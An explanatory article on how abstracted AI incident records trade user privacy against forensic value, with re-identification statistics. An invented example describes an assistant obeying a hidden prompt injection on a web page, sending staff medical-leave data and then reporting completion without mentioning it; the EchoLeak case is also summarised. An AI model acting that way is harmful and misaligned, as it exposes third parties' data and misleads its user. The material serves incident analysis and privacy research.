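# Privacy versus forensic value in abstracted AI incident records

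## What is an abstracted AI incident record?

An abstracted AI incident record describes what happened when an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused harm, or came close to it, without keeping the words exchanged between the system and its user. It usually covers a session, which is one continuous piece of work or conversation. The provider, the company that runs the system, can keep the full text of the session, known as the transcript, or delete it and keep a less detailed record, such as a list of coarse labels like "user made a request", "system opened a file" and "data sent out". The less detailed record exposes less about the user but also gives investigators less evidence, and there is still disagreement about how to balance the two.

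### What a transcript holds

Many AI systems now work as agents, in which a language model chooses its own steps and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line, so their transcripts record more than questions and answers. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, ran one such agent, the open-source assistant OpenClaw, and compared the computer's disk before and after each action. The session transcripts were the richest evidence on the machine. Each transcript file opens with a session identifier, a creation time and a working folder. The user's messages follow in full, and on some channels, such as Telegram, they include the sender's display name, handle and account number. The file also records every tool call with its exact arguments and, in a matching entry, whatever the tool returned. If the agent read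 a document, the transcript therefore contains the document's contents, and an examiner can recover that version after the original has changed.

The transcript may also hold reasoning, the text a model produces on the way to an answer or action. This reasoning is often partial, because the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return only a summary and an encrypted version. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from one Gemini model comprehensive, but they caution that models' stated reasoning often omits the cues that shaped the answer. OpenClaw also does not permanently store the exact context, meaning all the input the model received at a given step. Even a "full" transcript is therefore incomplete. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the file and leaves it on the disk.

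Much of this text is sensitive. *What should AI forget?* (2026), a taxonomy of sensitive information in AI conversations, includes diagnoses and medical bills, immigration and custody proceedings, job searches, workplace conflicts and confidential work. People sometimes share such things unintentionally. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), a study of people seeking health information, warns that users may reveal identifiers or intimate health details even under a clear disclaimer. Business customers add other sensitive material, such as the financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research mentioned in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

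The information may be about people other than the user. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies and describe how emails, calendars and shared documents bring information about friends and colleagues into sessions they never joined. They also found families, coworkers and even strangers sharing one account, so "the user" may be several people. Some sensitive facts are never stated in the text. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), participants told assistants what they needed without naming a diagnosis, but assistants can infer a disability from content and behaviour that a search for medical terms would miss.

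### An example session

In an invented example, Marta, the office manager of a small firm, asks her AI assistant to send an enquiry to a venue. The venue's web page contains an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for any AI assistant to attach the staff absence list. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that plants commands in material an agent will read.

| Time | What the transcript holds | Label |
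|---|---|---|
| 09:02:11 | Marta's request to ask Larch Hall whether it is free for the staff day on 12 June | `USER_REQUEST` |
| 09:02:19 | The address and full text of the venue's page, including the hidden line | `READ_EXTERNAL` |
| 09:02:31 | Reasoning that the venue needs absences to plan the catering, then the contents of the absence list, with two colleagues' medical leave | `READ_PRIVATE` |
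| 09:02:48 | The enquiry form as submitted, with the list attached, and the site's confirmation | `SEND_EXTERNAL` |
| 09:02:55 | A message to Marta that the enquiry has gone, with no mention of the list | `REPORT_DONE` |

The right-hand column, read from top to bottom, is a label sequence, which is an abstracted record made of labels from a fixed list, in the order the events occurred. The list here has twelve labels.

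| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| `USER_REQUEST` | The user asks for something |
| `USER_CORRECTION` | The user changes or withdraws an instruction |
| `USER_APPROVAL` | The user permits an action |
| `READ_EXTERNAL` | The assistant reads material from outside, such as a web page |
| `READ_PRIVATE` | The assistant reads the user's or employer's own data |
| `WRITE_PRIVATE` | The assistant creates or changes such data |
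| `RUN_CODE` | The assistant runs a program |
| `SEND_EXTERNAL` | The assistant sends data to an outside party |
| `ASK_PERMISSION` | The assistant asks before acting |
| `REFUSE` | The assistant declines |
| `TOOL_ERROR` | A tool fails |
| `REPORT_DONE` | The assistant says the task is complete |

All five labels in Marta's session are true, and each looks ordinary. A traveller who wants a passport scan attached to a hotel booking could produce the same sequence.

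*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data without any action by the user. The public advisories describe what happened but leave out the material that would show how and why the assistant followed the instructions.

### From full text to a count

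A provider can stop at many points between keeping everything and keeping a number. The table gives the main ones in order of detail.

| Record | Marta's session in this form | What the step removes |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | All the text above | Nothing |
| Transcript with identifiers masked | The same text, with PERSON-1 for Marta and VENUE-1 for Larch Hall | Names, addresses and account numbers, where the masking catches them |
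| Free-text summary | "While sending a venue enquiry, an assistant followed a hidden instruction and disclosed a staff file" | Exact wording, tool arguments, the contents of the page and the file |
| Label sequence with times | Five labels, from 09:02:11 to 09:02:55 | The subject of the session, the reasoning, and anything the list has no label for |
| Label sequence without times | Five labels in order | The date, the hour and the pauses |
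| One alert category with a severity | "Data disclosure, high" | The other steps and their order |
| Count over many users | "Data disclosure alerts in March: 212" | The individual session |

Abstracted records begin at the third row, since a masked transcript still keeps most of the text. The rows are ordered by detail, which corresponds only roughly to privacy. For example, a reader can identify Marta faster from a careless summary that names the firm than from a well-masked transcript.

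From the summary level down, a person or program has to decide what each event was. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts to work out what reports of attacks on agents should contain, gives the example of a click. The raw log shows that a user clicked on a certain region of a page, but the useful fact is that the user clicked "approve". Getting from one to the other takes judgement, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. A reviewer can correct a wrong label only while the transcript is still available.

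Pustozerova and colleagues want standardised reports to avoid narrative text and to use categories coarse enough that each one covers a fair number of reports. A rare combination of categories can point to one case if the categories are too fine, but overly coarse categories hide important differences between incidents.

Records of this kind already exist, usually with more data than the table shows. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for software logs, comes close to a label sequence with times. It requires each span, the log entry for one timed operation, to include the operation's name, such as "chat" or "execute_tool". It leaves out the messages unless the operator opts in, and warns that they are likely to contain personal data. It also recommends recording a response identifier and the number of input and output tokens (the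 word fragments that models read and write), and calls for a conversation identifier where one is available.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, a monitoring system the company previewed in August 2026, produces a similar single alert. Automated checks run over text that the customer stores or holds the keys to, and OpenAI sees only an alert's category and severity unless the customer shares more. But the safety alert in OpenAI's API also includes an identifier and a creation time.

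Counts can also expose individual incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the rules for publishing totals, files crafted reports, and combines them with the published figures to infer details of a competitor's incident.

### What can identify a user

Names are only the most obvious of the possible identifiers in a session record:

- Names, email addresses, phone numbers, usernames, insurance numbers and the account numbers of messaging services.
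- Identifiers for the session, conversation, response or alert, and the keys an agent used to log in to a tool. These mean little to an outsider, but whoever issued them can often look them up.
- Network addresses, folder names and model names. A company's custom model may carry a name that only that company uses.
- Times, pauses, durations, token counts and costs.
- Clues in the content, such as an employer, a town, a rare illness, an in-house tool or a way of writing.
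- The pattern of behaviour itself: which labels occur, how often and in what order.

Masking mainly addresses the first group. Replacing text with labels removes most of the clues in the content, and dropping times removes part of the fourth group. A label sequence is itself the pattern of behaviour, so the pattern remains as long as the record keeps the sequence.

### Privacy and forensic value

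Privacy can fail in three ways. Singling out means isolating one person's record in a dataset, even without knowing the person's name. Linking means connecting records that belong to the same person, or connecting an unnamed record to a known person, which is called re-identification. Inference means learning a sensitive fact from the record, even one that isn't written there. All three depend on auxiliary information, which is what someone already knows about a person from outside the record and can match against it. For example, a colleague who saw Marta start her enquiry just after nine might find only one matching session in the firm's records. Inference can also harm people who never used the assistant. In Marta's session, the two colleagues on medical leave have more to lose than she does.

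Four kinds of people might try to identify a user, and they start from very different knowledge.

- An insider at the provider may have the account table, which turns a session identifier into a name at once.
- A recipient of shared incident data, such as a regulator, a researcher or another company, has the record without the table, but may hold other datasets to compare it with.
- An employer knows who was at work, on which project and on which machine. Where the customer stores the text, as Private Safety Processing allows, the employer may also have the transcript itself, so keeping content from the provider does nothing to keep it from the boss.
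- A member of the public has only what is published, plus news reports and whatever the user has posted about the episode.

Forensic value is how far a record lets an investigator establish what happened, why, and whether it happened elsewhere. Investigators first need to know that something went wrong. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Such a report can arrive after the provider has decided what to keep. Investigators also need to work out whether Marta, the web page or the model's own misjudgement caused the disclosure, and to find similar cases, such as other sessions in which an assistant read the same page. Finally, they need a record that would satisfy someone with reason to doubt it, such as a court. One record can serve some of these needs much better than others. For example, an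 investigator might use the count in the table's last row to spot a sudden rise in disclosures, but couldn't use it to explain any of them.

### Why the choice is live

OpenAI and Anthropic both argued that some attacks are visible only across several requests, but they disagreed on whether the provider must keep the text to catch them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) contrasts OpenAI's new system with Anthropic's rule, later softened, that business customers of its most capable models accept 30 days of retention. Many business customers want zero data retention, an agreement that the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after processing a request. OpenAI says that compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations.

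Proposals for sharing incident data also face a tension between privacy and forensic value. Ezell and colleagues would put redacted logs in the incident report and have developers store complete ones for a limited period in case an investigator asks for them. Sidhu and colleagues accept that collecting less personal data can leave logs too coarse to trace an incident. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the evidence an organisation logs from the part it discloses. Their table of what to capture begins with the full message history and every reasoning token, while they want standardised reports to use coarse categories. They leave open how detailed the disclosed part should be.

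## How can a list of coarse labels point to one person?

A sequence of coarse labels can point to one person because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. With the twelve labels used for Marta's session, there are 144 possible two-step sequences and about 62 billion (12^10) possible ten-step sequences. If 10 million users each produced one ten-step session, there would be roughly 6,200 possible sequences per user.

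Most of that number comes from the order of the steps. A provider could drop the order and keep only the counts, for example four `READ_EXTERNAL`, three `RUN_CODE` and three `WRITE_PRIVATE`. There are 352,716 ways to divide ten steps among twelve labels (the binomial coefficient "21 choose 10"), so 10 million users would average about 28 per set of counts.

Neither figure gives the number of people who share a real sequence, because both treat every possibility as equally likely.

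### Why real sessions use far fewer sequences

Some labels are much more common than others. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The Claude Code sessions involved 54 different tools and the Codex sessions 31, but three tools made up over 80% of the calls in Claude Code and 95% in Codex.

Labels also follow one another predictably. For instance, `USER_APPROVAL` will usually come right after `ASK_PERMISSION`. *AutoTool* (Jia and Li, 2025) found that, in simulated science tasks, an agent's "go to" actions were immediately followed by "look around" 88.7% of the time.

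Entropy measures this unpredictability in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a step takes label i with probability p_i, its entropy is −Σ p_i log₂ p_i. Twelve equally likely labels give log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, and unequal probabilities give less. The entropy per step, h, is the average uncertainty about the next label once the earlier ones are known. In Jia and Li's data, it was 3.50 bits ignoring earlier tool calls, 2.52 given the previous call, and 1.93 given the previous two. The last figure is probably a little low, because they estimated what follows each possible pair from only 6,014 calls.

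### How many users share a typical sequence

The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. Over a long sequence, the likely and unlikely steps average out, so a typical sequence of length L has a probability of about 2^(−hL), where h is the entropy rate in bits per step. Among N users, the expected number who share that sequence is about N·2^(−hL).

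Suppose a sequence carries h = 1.5 bits per step and there are 10 million users. A ten-step sequence then carries 15 bits, and 2^15 is 32,768, so about 305 users share a typical one. A 20-step sequence carries 30 bits, and 2^30 is about 1.07 billion, so the expected number of other users with the same sequence is about 0.009. Someone with a typical 20-step sequence therefore has less than a 1% chance of sharing it with anyone else.

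The value of 1.5 bits is a plausible assumption. If three of 31 tools account for 95% of calls, as in Codex, the entropy can't exceed about 2.0 bits per call, and patterns in the order of calls reduce it further. Small changes in h matter a lot, as the table shows for 10 million users.

| Entropy per step | Users sharing a typical 10-step sequence | Users sharing a typical 20-step sequence | Length at which the expected number falls to one |
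|---|---|---|---|
| 3.58 bits (all labels equally likely) | 0.0002 | Practically none | 6.5 steps |
| 2.5 bits | 0.3 | Practically none | 9.3 steps |
| 2.0 bits | 10 | 0.00001 | 11.6 steps |
| 1.5 bits | 305 | 0.009 | 15.5 steps |
| 1.0 bit | 9,800 | 10 | 23.3 steps |

The estimate assumes that each user contributes one sequence, that users act independently and have the same habits, and that the pattern of behaviour doesn't drift during the session. It also assumes that the sequence is long enough for the averaging to work. Ten steps is short, so 305 is best read as "a few hundred". Real users have different jobs and routines. For example, accountants closing the month's books may share sequences that hardly anyone else produces.

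In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) found that simpler models badly overestimated how many people would be unique in phone location data. These included a simple combinatorial model and models that treated all places or all times as equally likely.

### Why incidents stand out

The number of users who share a sequence can be far from the typical figure. Suppose that at every step one label has a 70% chance of coming next, and the others share the remaining 30% unevenly, so that the entropy is still about 1.5 bits. The most common ten-step sequence has a probability of 0.7^10, so about 282,000 of the 10 million users share it. Replacing three of its steps with labels that each had a 1% chance reduces the expected number of users to 0.8.

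Incidents often contain steps like these, such as a refusal followed by the refused action, or a run of corrections that the assistant ignores, and analysts look for them. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) describes agent runs as sequences of action labels and flags rare four-step patterns as possible signs of a nonstandard workflow. Rarity helps an analyst find a failure, but it also reduces the number of users the record could belong to. Not every incident is unusual at this level. Marta's five labels looked ordinary, which protects her but makes the record less useful.

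An average such as h can't show this spread. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) argue in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* that 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth only if all combinations are equally likely. The popular 33-bit rule omits this condition and is based only on 2^33 being larger than the world's population. In their model, data with 40 bits of entropy would correctly identify 99% of the world's population if rare combinations thin out quickly, but only 45% if the data have a long tail of them. With a long tail, the number of unique people also keeps rising as the population grows, so a provider can't assume that gaining users makes its unusual sessions harder to link to a person.

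### What the other fields add

An abstracted record usually contains more than labels. Each additional bit of information that an attacker can match halves the group of users who fit the record, provided it is independent of the rest. The table starts from the 305 users who share a typical ten-step sequence.

| Extra detail | Bits added | Users left |
|---|---|---|
| The day, out of 30 | 4.9 | 10 |
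| The day and the hour | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| The day and the minute | 15.4 | 0.007 |
| A model version with a 7.7% share of use | 3.7 | 23 |
| A second ten-step session by the same user | 15 | 0.009 |

The figures for time are upper limits on the average number of bits, because they are calculated as if all times were equally busy. If everyone worked only on the month's 22 weekdays, the day would add 4.5 bits. A session at 3 a.m. on a Sunday narrows the group by more than the table's figures, and one at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday narrows it by less.

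Times can identify people even without labels. *The Third-Party Access Effect* (2026) found that knowing four of the minutes when a student was active was enough to single out 91.3% of the students in one dataset from a learning platform. Coarser times reduce this risk. *Quantifying the Re-identification Risk of Event Logs for Process Mining* (Nuñez von Voigt, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues, 2020) found that four events with exact times singled out every patient in a hospital log, while four events with only the day singled out 31%.

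Adding random shifts to dates may achieve less. *Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017) studied medical billing records that the Australian government had published for about 2.9 million people, with every date shifted by up to two weeks. More than 55,000 women were still unique based on their year of birth and the dates on which they gave birth. Shifts of up to 90 days would have left more than 9,000 unique and spoiled the data for many studies.

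Session length can identify people even if the provider keeps only a step count, and a full label sequence already reveals it. Lengths vary widely. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median session had 25 tool calls, a tenth had at least 176 and one in a hundred had at least 1,438. If each call produced a label, most of these sessions would exceed the 15.5 steps at which a typical sequence stops being shared under the 1.5-bit assumption. The few very long sessions raise the average to 101.4. *TraceDance* (2026) reports lower averages for deployed agents, with 52.4 tool calls per session in Claude Code and 22.2 in OpenClaw.

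A record that labels only the user's messages is much shorter. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, examined 4,782 sessions from JetBrains' programming tools and found that 50.9% contained a single user message. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) found that nearly half of 3.97 million search sessions consisted of one query. A single label is hard to trace to one user, unless the provider also records the time to the minute.

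The model version usually adds little identifying information, but it can add a lot for people with unusual set-ups. In Zhu and colleagues' data, one version accounted for 63.1% of Claude use, so it adds only 0.7 bits. The versions outside the top five together accounted for 1.5%, so each adds at least 6 bits. A version also gives a rough date, so the information it adds partly overlaps with that from a timestamp.

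A stable pseudonym, a code that stays the same each time a person appears, joins that person's sessions into one long record. Two ten-step sessions identify a person about as well as one 20-step session, or somewhat less well if the person does the same thing every day, because the second session is easy to predict from the first. The pseudonym also makes being identified more harmful, since an attacker who recognises one session gets all the others. Zhu and colleagues removed all messages and tool text from the data they released but kept timestamps, token counts and stable pseudonyms for the users, which their analysis needed. It takes only 5.4 bits of information to pick out one person among 43.

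### Unicity

The estimates so far assume that the attacker knows the whole sequence, but in practice an attacker may know only a few moments of it. Unicity measures how often those few moments are enough to single out one person.

Let a dataset hold N records, D_1 to D_N, one for each user. Each record is a set of points, and a point might be a label together with its time. For each user i, draw p points at random from D_i and call them M_i. The user is unique if D_i is the only record in the dataset that contains all the points in M_i. Unicity is the share of users for whom this holds:

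ε_p = (1/N) Σ δ_i, where δ_i = 1 if |{j : M_i ⊆ D_j}| = 1, and δ_i = 0 otherwise.

A unicity of ε_4 = 0.9 means that four random points from each user's record single out 90% of the users. Researchers have found values of about this size in phone and card data and in some event logs. *On the Unicity of Smartphone Applications* (2015) interprets unicity as the probability that someone who knows a given number of a person's apps can single out that person's record.

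Testing with random points probably understates the risk from a determined attacker. Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues drew points at random to avoid guessing what an attacker knows, and they expect well-chosen points would single out more people. For example, a colleague is more likely to remember the assistant emailing the wrong client than opening a spreadsheet for the fourth time. Unicity is also an average, so it can be low even when a few people can be identified from almost any one of their points.

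### From a unique record to a named person

A unique record still has no name on it, so an attacker needs auxiliary information to re-identify its user.

An employer may already hold such information. Zhu and colleagues explain that Claude Code and Codex both save a log of each session by default, with a timestamp on every event. An employer who can read the logs on staff computers could turn them into labels and search for the same sequences in a shared set of incident records. It might then learn, for example, that the provider had classed an employee's session as a safety incident. If the record also shows which firm it came from, perhaps through a custom model's name, far fewer people could match it. In a firm of 200 people, the expected number who share a typical ten-step sequence is 200/32,768, or 0.006.

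Public code is another source of identifying information. Programmers save their changes as commits, which normally carry an author's name and a time, and many publish them. Code written in an agent session can end up in these commits, and *SWE-chat* (2026) traces how much of it does. Some developers also publish the conversations themselves. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) collected 14,789 sessions from timestamped chat histories in 1,441 GitHub repositories. Anyone could label those histories and compare the labels with a supposedly anonymous release.

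The attacker must also know that the person is in the data. Suppose a provider publishes the sessions of 10,000 of its 10 million users. A typical ten-step sequence in that file, shared by about 305 of the provider's users, has roughly a 74% chance of being unique there. An attacker who matches a unique sequence to Marta without knowing whether she is in the file has about one chance in 300 of being right, but one who knows she is in it, perhaps because she complained publicly about the incident, can be sure. *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets* (2017) similarly points out that a unicity test always has a correct match to find, because it compares a record with itself, whereas when two real datasets are compared, most records in one may have no counterpart in the other.

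Culnane and colleagues found a billing record for a tuberculosis test that seemed to fit an Australian senator, and they were fairly confident because the disease is so rare in Australia. They then found four such tests in national statistics for the same state, period and age group, and the match turned out to be wrong. Such errors still give them little comfort, because an attacker may know other facts that confirm a match, or may not need to be certain.

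The probability that a match is correct can be calculated. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) shows that a person whose details have probability p is unique among n people with probability (1−p)^(n−1). For the sequence with three rare steps, this gives 44%. The chance that a match is correct is higher, at 68%, because an attacker choosing between two or three candidates will sometimes pick the right one.

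Errors in the labels make matching harder. Slinko and colleagues had three AI models sort user messages into 16 types of task, and the models agreed on only 76.1% of the labels. If an attacker's labels matched the provider's at that rate, independently at each step, all ten would match only 6.5% of the time. An attacker who accepted up to three mismatches would match the right record about 80% of the time, but would also match other people's records. Even with twelve equally likely labels, about 27 of the 10 million users would then match by chance, and with realistic, uneven labels many more would. This protection is weaker for tool calls, because software can often assign the label from the tool's name, so the attacker's labels will nearly always agree with the provider's.

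## How identifying are other kinds of behavioural records?

Across studies of phone, payment, hospital, browsing and app records, the share of people whose records are unique ranges from none to all. Much of the difference depends on whether the record includes times and on how much the attacker knows.

### Places and purchases

In the best-known study, from 2013, de Montjoye, Hidalgo, Verleysen and Blondel examined the phone locations of 1.5 million people. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of them, as Farzanehfar and colleagues recount in their own location study. An attacker could collect such points by reading geotagged posts or seeing someone make a call. Making the places and times coarser reduced the risk only slowly.

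A rough calculation shows why a few known points can identify someone even in coarse location data. If each point fits one person in 1,000 and the points are independent, four together fit one person in a trillion. If each point is made ten times coarser, it fits one person in 100, and four together still fit only one in 100 million. Among 1.5 million people, that means an average of 0.015 other matches. Real movements aren't independent, since neighbours often commute along the same routes, so the true numbers are less extreme. But each extra point still reverses much of the privacy gained by coarsening.

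The figure isn't always as high as 95%. In phone data from Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (2015) found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and that further points raised the share only to about 80%. People who leave few traces are harder to single out, even if an attacker learns a lot about the rest of their lives. Only 37% of the Shenzhen users called frequently, compared with 80% in the paper's American data.

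Card payments gave a similar result. *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) studied three months of transactions by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The records listed the shop, day and price of each transaction, without names or account numbers. Knowing the shop and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of the people. Knowing the approximate prices as well raised unicity (the share of people who could be singled out) by 22% on average.

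They then coarsened all three details by grouping the days into 15-day periods, the shops into clusters of 350 neighbours, and the prices into wide bands, so that a payment of $15.13 became "$5 to $16". Four purchases now singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten singled out more than 80%. An attacker needed to know more purchases than before, but three months of shopping still contained enough to single out most people. A long AI session could likewise be singled out despite coarse labels, provided the attacker knows many of its steps.

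The risk also varied by gender and income. Four purchases singled out 93% of women and 89% of men, and 93% of people with high incomes and 88% of those with low incomes. The factor that best separated these groups was how people divided their visits among shops.

### Hospital logs and other lists of activities

Of these records, event logs are the most similar to label sequences. Organisations use them to follow processes such as hospital stays or loan applications, and each case is an ordered list of activities from a fixed vocabulary. Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues tested 12 public logs in which each case referred to a person. The logs held between 20 and 150,370 cases. Ten of them used 34 or fewer kinds of activity, not much more than the 12 labels used for Marta's session.

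The researchers measured unicity by treating random events from each case as the known points. They repeated the test with different columns of the log removed to find out which details made people identifiable.

One log covers 1,049 patients with suspected sepsis at a Dutch hospital. It records 16 kinds of activity, with an average of 14 events per patient.

| What the attacker can match | Patients singled out |
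|---|---|
| Four activities with exact times | 100% |
| All activities with the day only | 70% |
| Four activities with the day only | 31% |
| Activities, departments and age group, without times | About 37% |
| Activities and age group, without times | At most 9% |

Removing the age group as well can only lower the last figure, so activities alone singled out no more than 9% of these patients.

The 100% figure assumes that the times in the log are true, but the publishers randomly shifted the start of each patient's stay before releasing the data and moved the later events by the same amount. This protects a patient from someone who knows when they arrived, but less from someone who knows the gaps between events, because the shift preserves those gaps. A provider that shifts the start time of an AI session but keeps the pauses would leave the session open to the same kind of identification.

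In the other logs too, activities with times generally gave high uniqueness, and activities alone gave low uniqueness except in two logs, which had many kinds of activity and cases of very different lengths. In 11 of the 12 logs, uniqueness exceeded 62% with at least one combination of details. The remaining log had no unique cases, which Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues attribute to its small vocabulary and its use of days instead of exact times.

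The low figures for activities alone are encouraging for anyone who wants to share label sequences, but they come from a weak attacker. The test ignores the order of the known events, and it counts another case as a match even if that case contains many further events. Take three short sessions:

- `READ_EXTERNAL`, `SEND_EXTERNAL`
- `SEND_EXTERNAL`, `READ_EXTERNAL`
- `READ_EXTERNAL`, `RUN_CODE`, `SEND_EXTERNAL`

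Someone who knows only that a session included `READ_EXTERNAL` and `SEND_EXTERNAL` can't tell these sessions apart, but someone with the complete sequence can pick out the first. The hospital figures therefore estimate the risk from a colleague who remembers a few steps, and understate the risk from an employer with a full log. Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues accept that someone who knew the order of events could single out more people from fewer events.

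The results also show that checking only a record's descriptive fields isn't enough to judge how identifying it is. In one log, fixed details about the person singled out only 1.1% of cases, while the activities and their attached details, without times, singled out 84.4%.

### Rare choices and stable habits

Even without times, a record of the apps someone uses can single them out, and rare apps can make this much more likely. In *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage*, Sekara, Alessandretti and colleagues (2021) studied 3.5 million people in 33 countries, using only a list of the apps each person had used over a year. Four apps chosen at random from a person's list singled out 21.8% of people, while the four least popular singled out 91.2%. The researchers consider neither selection realistic for an attacker, and treat the figures as a baseline and an upper bound.

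The gap exists because a few apps have millions of users and most of the 1.1 million apps in the data have very few. A list of twelve labels has no such rare entries. Almost every regular user of an assistant will produce `READ_EXTERNAL` at some point, so one label identifies no one, and only a combination of labels can be rare. This advantage disappears if the provider uses tool names as labels, because a tool that one company built for itself is like an app with a handful of users.

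Uniqueness also varied by season and country. With five random apps, the share of unique people was 4.1 percentage points higher in the summer months, when people used more travel, weather and sports apps. In equal samples of 20,000 people per country, five apps singled out 41.2% of Finns and 66.5% of Americans. A provider that measures uniqueness in incident records from only one month or market could get a figure that is wrong for other months or markets.

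Browsing records show that even a vocabulary of 25 items can distinguish many people in a group of about two thousand. *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* (Oliveira, Yang and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,148 people in Germany for a month and found that 95% had a unique list of four most-visited sites. About 80% still had a unique list when the study counted only visits to the 100 most popular sites, and about half did when it counted only the top 25. There are 12,650 ways to choose four sites out of 25, several times the number of people in the study, so the many shared lists show that people's habits were far from evenly spread, as the entropy estimates for label sequences would lead one to expect.

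These attackers mostly know facts from the period that the record covers. In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) tested an attacker who knows how a person behaved in a different week. They trained a neural network to turn one week of someone's calls and texts into a list of numbers, called a profile. The training pushed profiles of the same person closer together and profiles of different people further apart. To find a target, the attacker builds a profile from the known week and looks for the nearest one in the anonymous data. The attack doesn't need the same pseudonyms to appear in both datasets.

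Among 43,606 phone subscribers, a profile based on a person's own calls and texts picked out the right record 14.7% of the time after one week. Adding the calls and texts of that person's contacts raised this to 52.4%. Accuracy fell slowly, reaching 5.8% after 20 weeks without the contacts' data and 24.3% with it. It dipped in weeks with a national holiday, which suggests that the matching relied on people's weekly routines. An abstracted record normally covers one user and not that user's contacts, so the figures without contacts' data are the better comparison.

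Creţu and colleagues also rebuilt an attack from 2014 and ran it on the same data. With the contacts' data included, the older attack identified 0.3% of people, while their own identified 52.4%. Anyone who had relied on the older attack to judge the records safe to publish would have been proved badly wrong a few years later, with no way to recall the records.

### From a sample to the whole population

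Critics argued that *Unique in the shopping mall* overstated the danger. A person who is unique among 1.1 million cardholders may have the same purchase pattern as many people elsewhere in the country, and an attacker must already know several of that person's purchases to attempt a match. Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015), in *Supplementary Materials for How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, supported a formal comment in *Science* that said the study had overestimated the risk and that proper anonymisation would prevent re-identification. INFORMS's *Let's be reasonable about data privacy* (2015) complained that the study made the risks seem "astronomical".

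De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, replied that the critics had anonymised a synthetic dataset that did not resemble modern data with many details per person. They argued that the critics' methods fail on real data of that kind, and concluded that policy should not rely on removing identifiers. The critics had proposed k-anonymity, which makes each record look like several others. Whether k-anonymity works is a separate question from whether a sample exaggerates uniqueness.

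A sample can exaggerate how many people are unique. If each person in a population of a million has exactly one double, nobody is unique. But in a random sample of 200,000 of them, about 80% would look unique because their doubles were left out.

El Emam, a privacy researcher, used this reasoning to estimate that only about 1% of people would be unique in a card dataset of some 20 million. His method assumes that everyone is either unique or has exactly one double. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested it on phone locations, where they knew the answer. In a sample of 200,000 people, two points singled out 86%. If u is the share of people who are unique in the full million, El Emam's assumption gives

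0.86 = u + 0.8(1 − u), so u = 0.3.

The true share was about 0.7. The method's estimate was too low because a person with only one double looks unique in a sample more often than a person with several. The method therefore attributes as much of the 86% as possible to chance in the sampling, and Farzanehfar and colleagues proved that it always gives the lowest estimate consistent with the sample.

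Their own model estimates that four points would single out 93% of people in a country of 60 million. They also calculated a lower bound that doesn't depend on the model's details. Uniqueness falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows, so a straight line that continues the current rate of decline must stay below the real curve. That line gives at least 22% with four points and at least 87% with five. Population size had much less effect than the critics supposed, at least for location data that record people's movements hourly over three months.

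The event logs suggest that the gap between uniqueness in a log and in the wider population can be larger when the data contains fewer details. One log covers 43,809 farmers' applications for European Union payments. The payment amount alone made 40.9% of them unique in the log, but Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues estimated that it would make only 16.1% unique in the wider population. These estimates are rough. With more details included, the population estimate rose to 97.1%, above the 84.5% observed in the log. That can't be right if the log is a random sample, because a larger population only adds possible matches.

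Rocher and colleagues offer a more general way to extrapolate. They model correctness, written κ, which is the share of people an attacker would identify correctly if forced to guess among all the records that match. In a group of five people with identical records, each has a one-in-five chance of being identified, so the group yields one correct guess on average. A group of any other size also yields one. Correctness is therefore the number of different patterns present divided by the number of people. If pattern i has probability π_i, then among n people

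κ(n) = (1/n) Σ [1 − (1 − π_i)^n],

where the bracket is the probability that at least one person has the pattern.

Applied to the ten-step label sequences with 15 bits of entropy, and treating all 32,768 patterns as equally likely, the formula gives the following.

| Number of users | Users identified correctly |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 86% |
| 100,000 | 31% |
| 1 million | 3.3% |
| 10 million | 0.3% |

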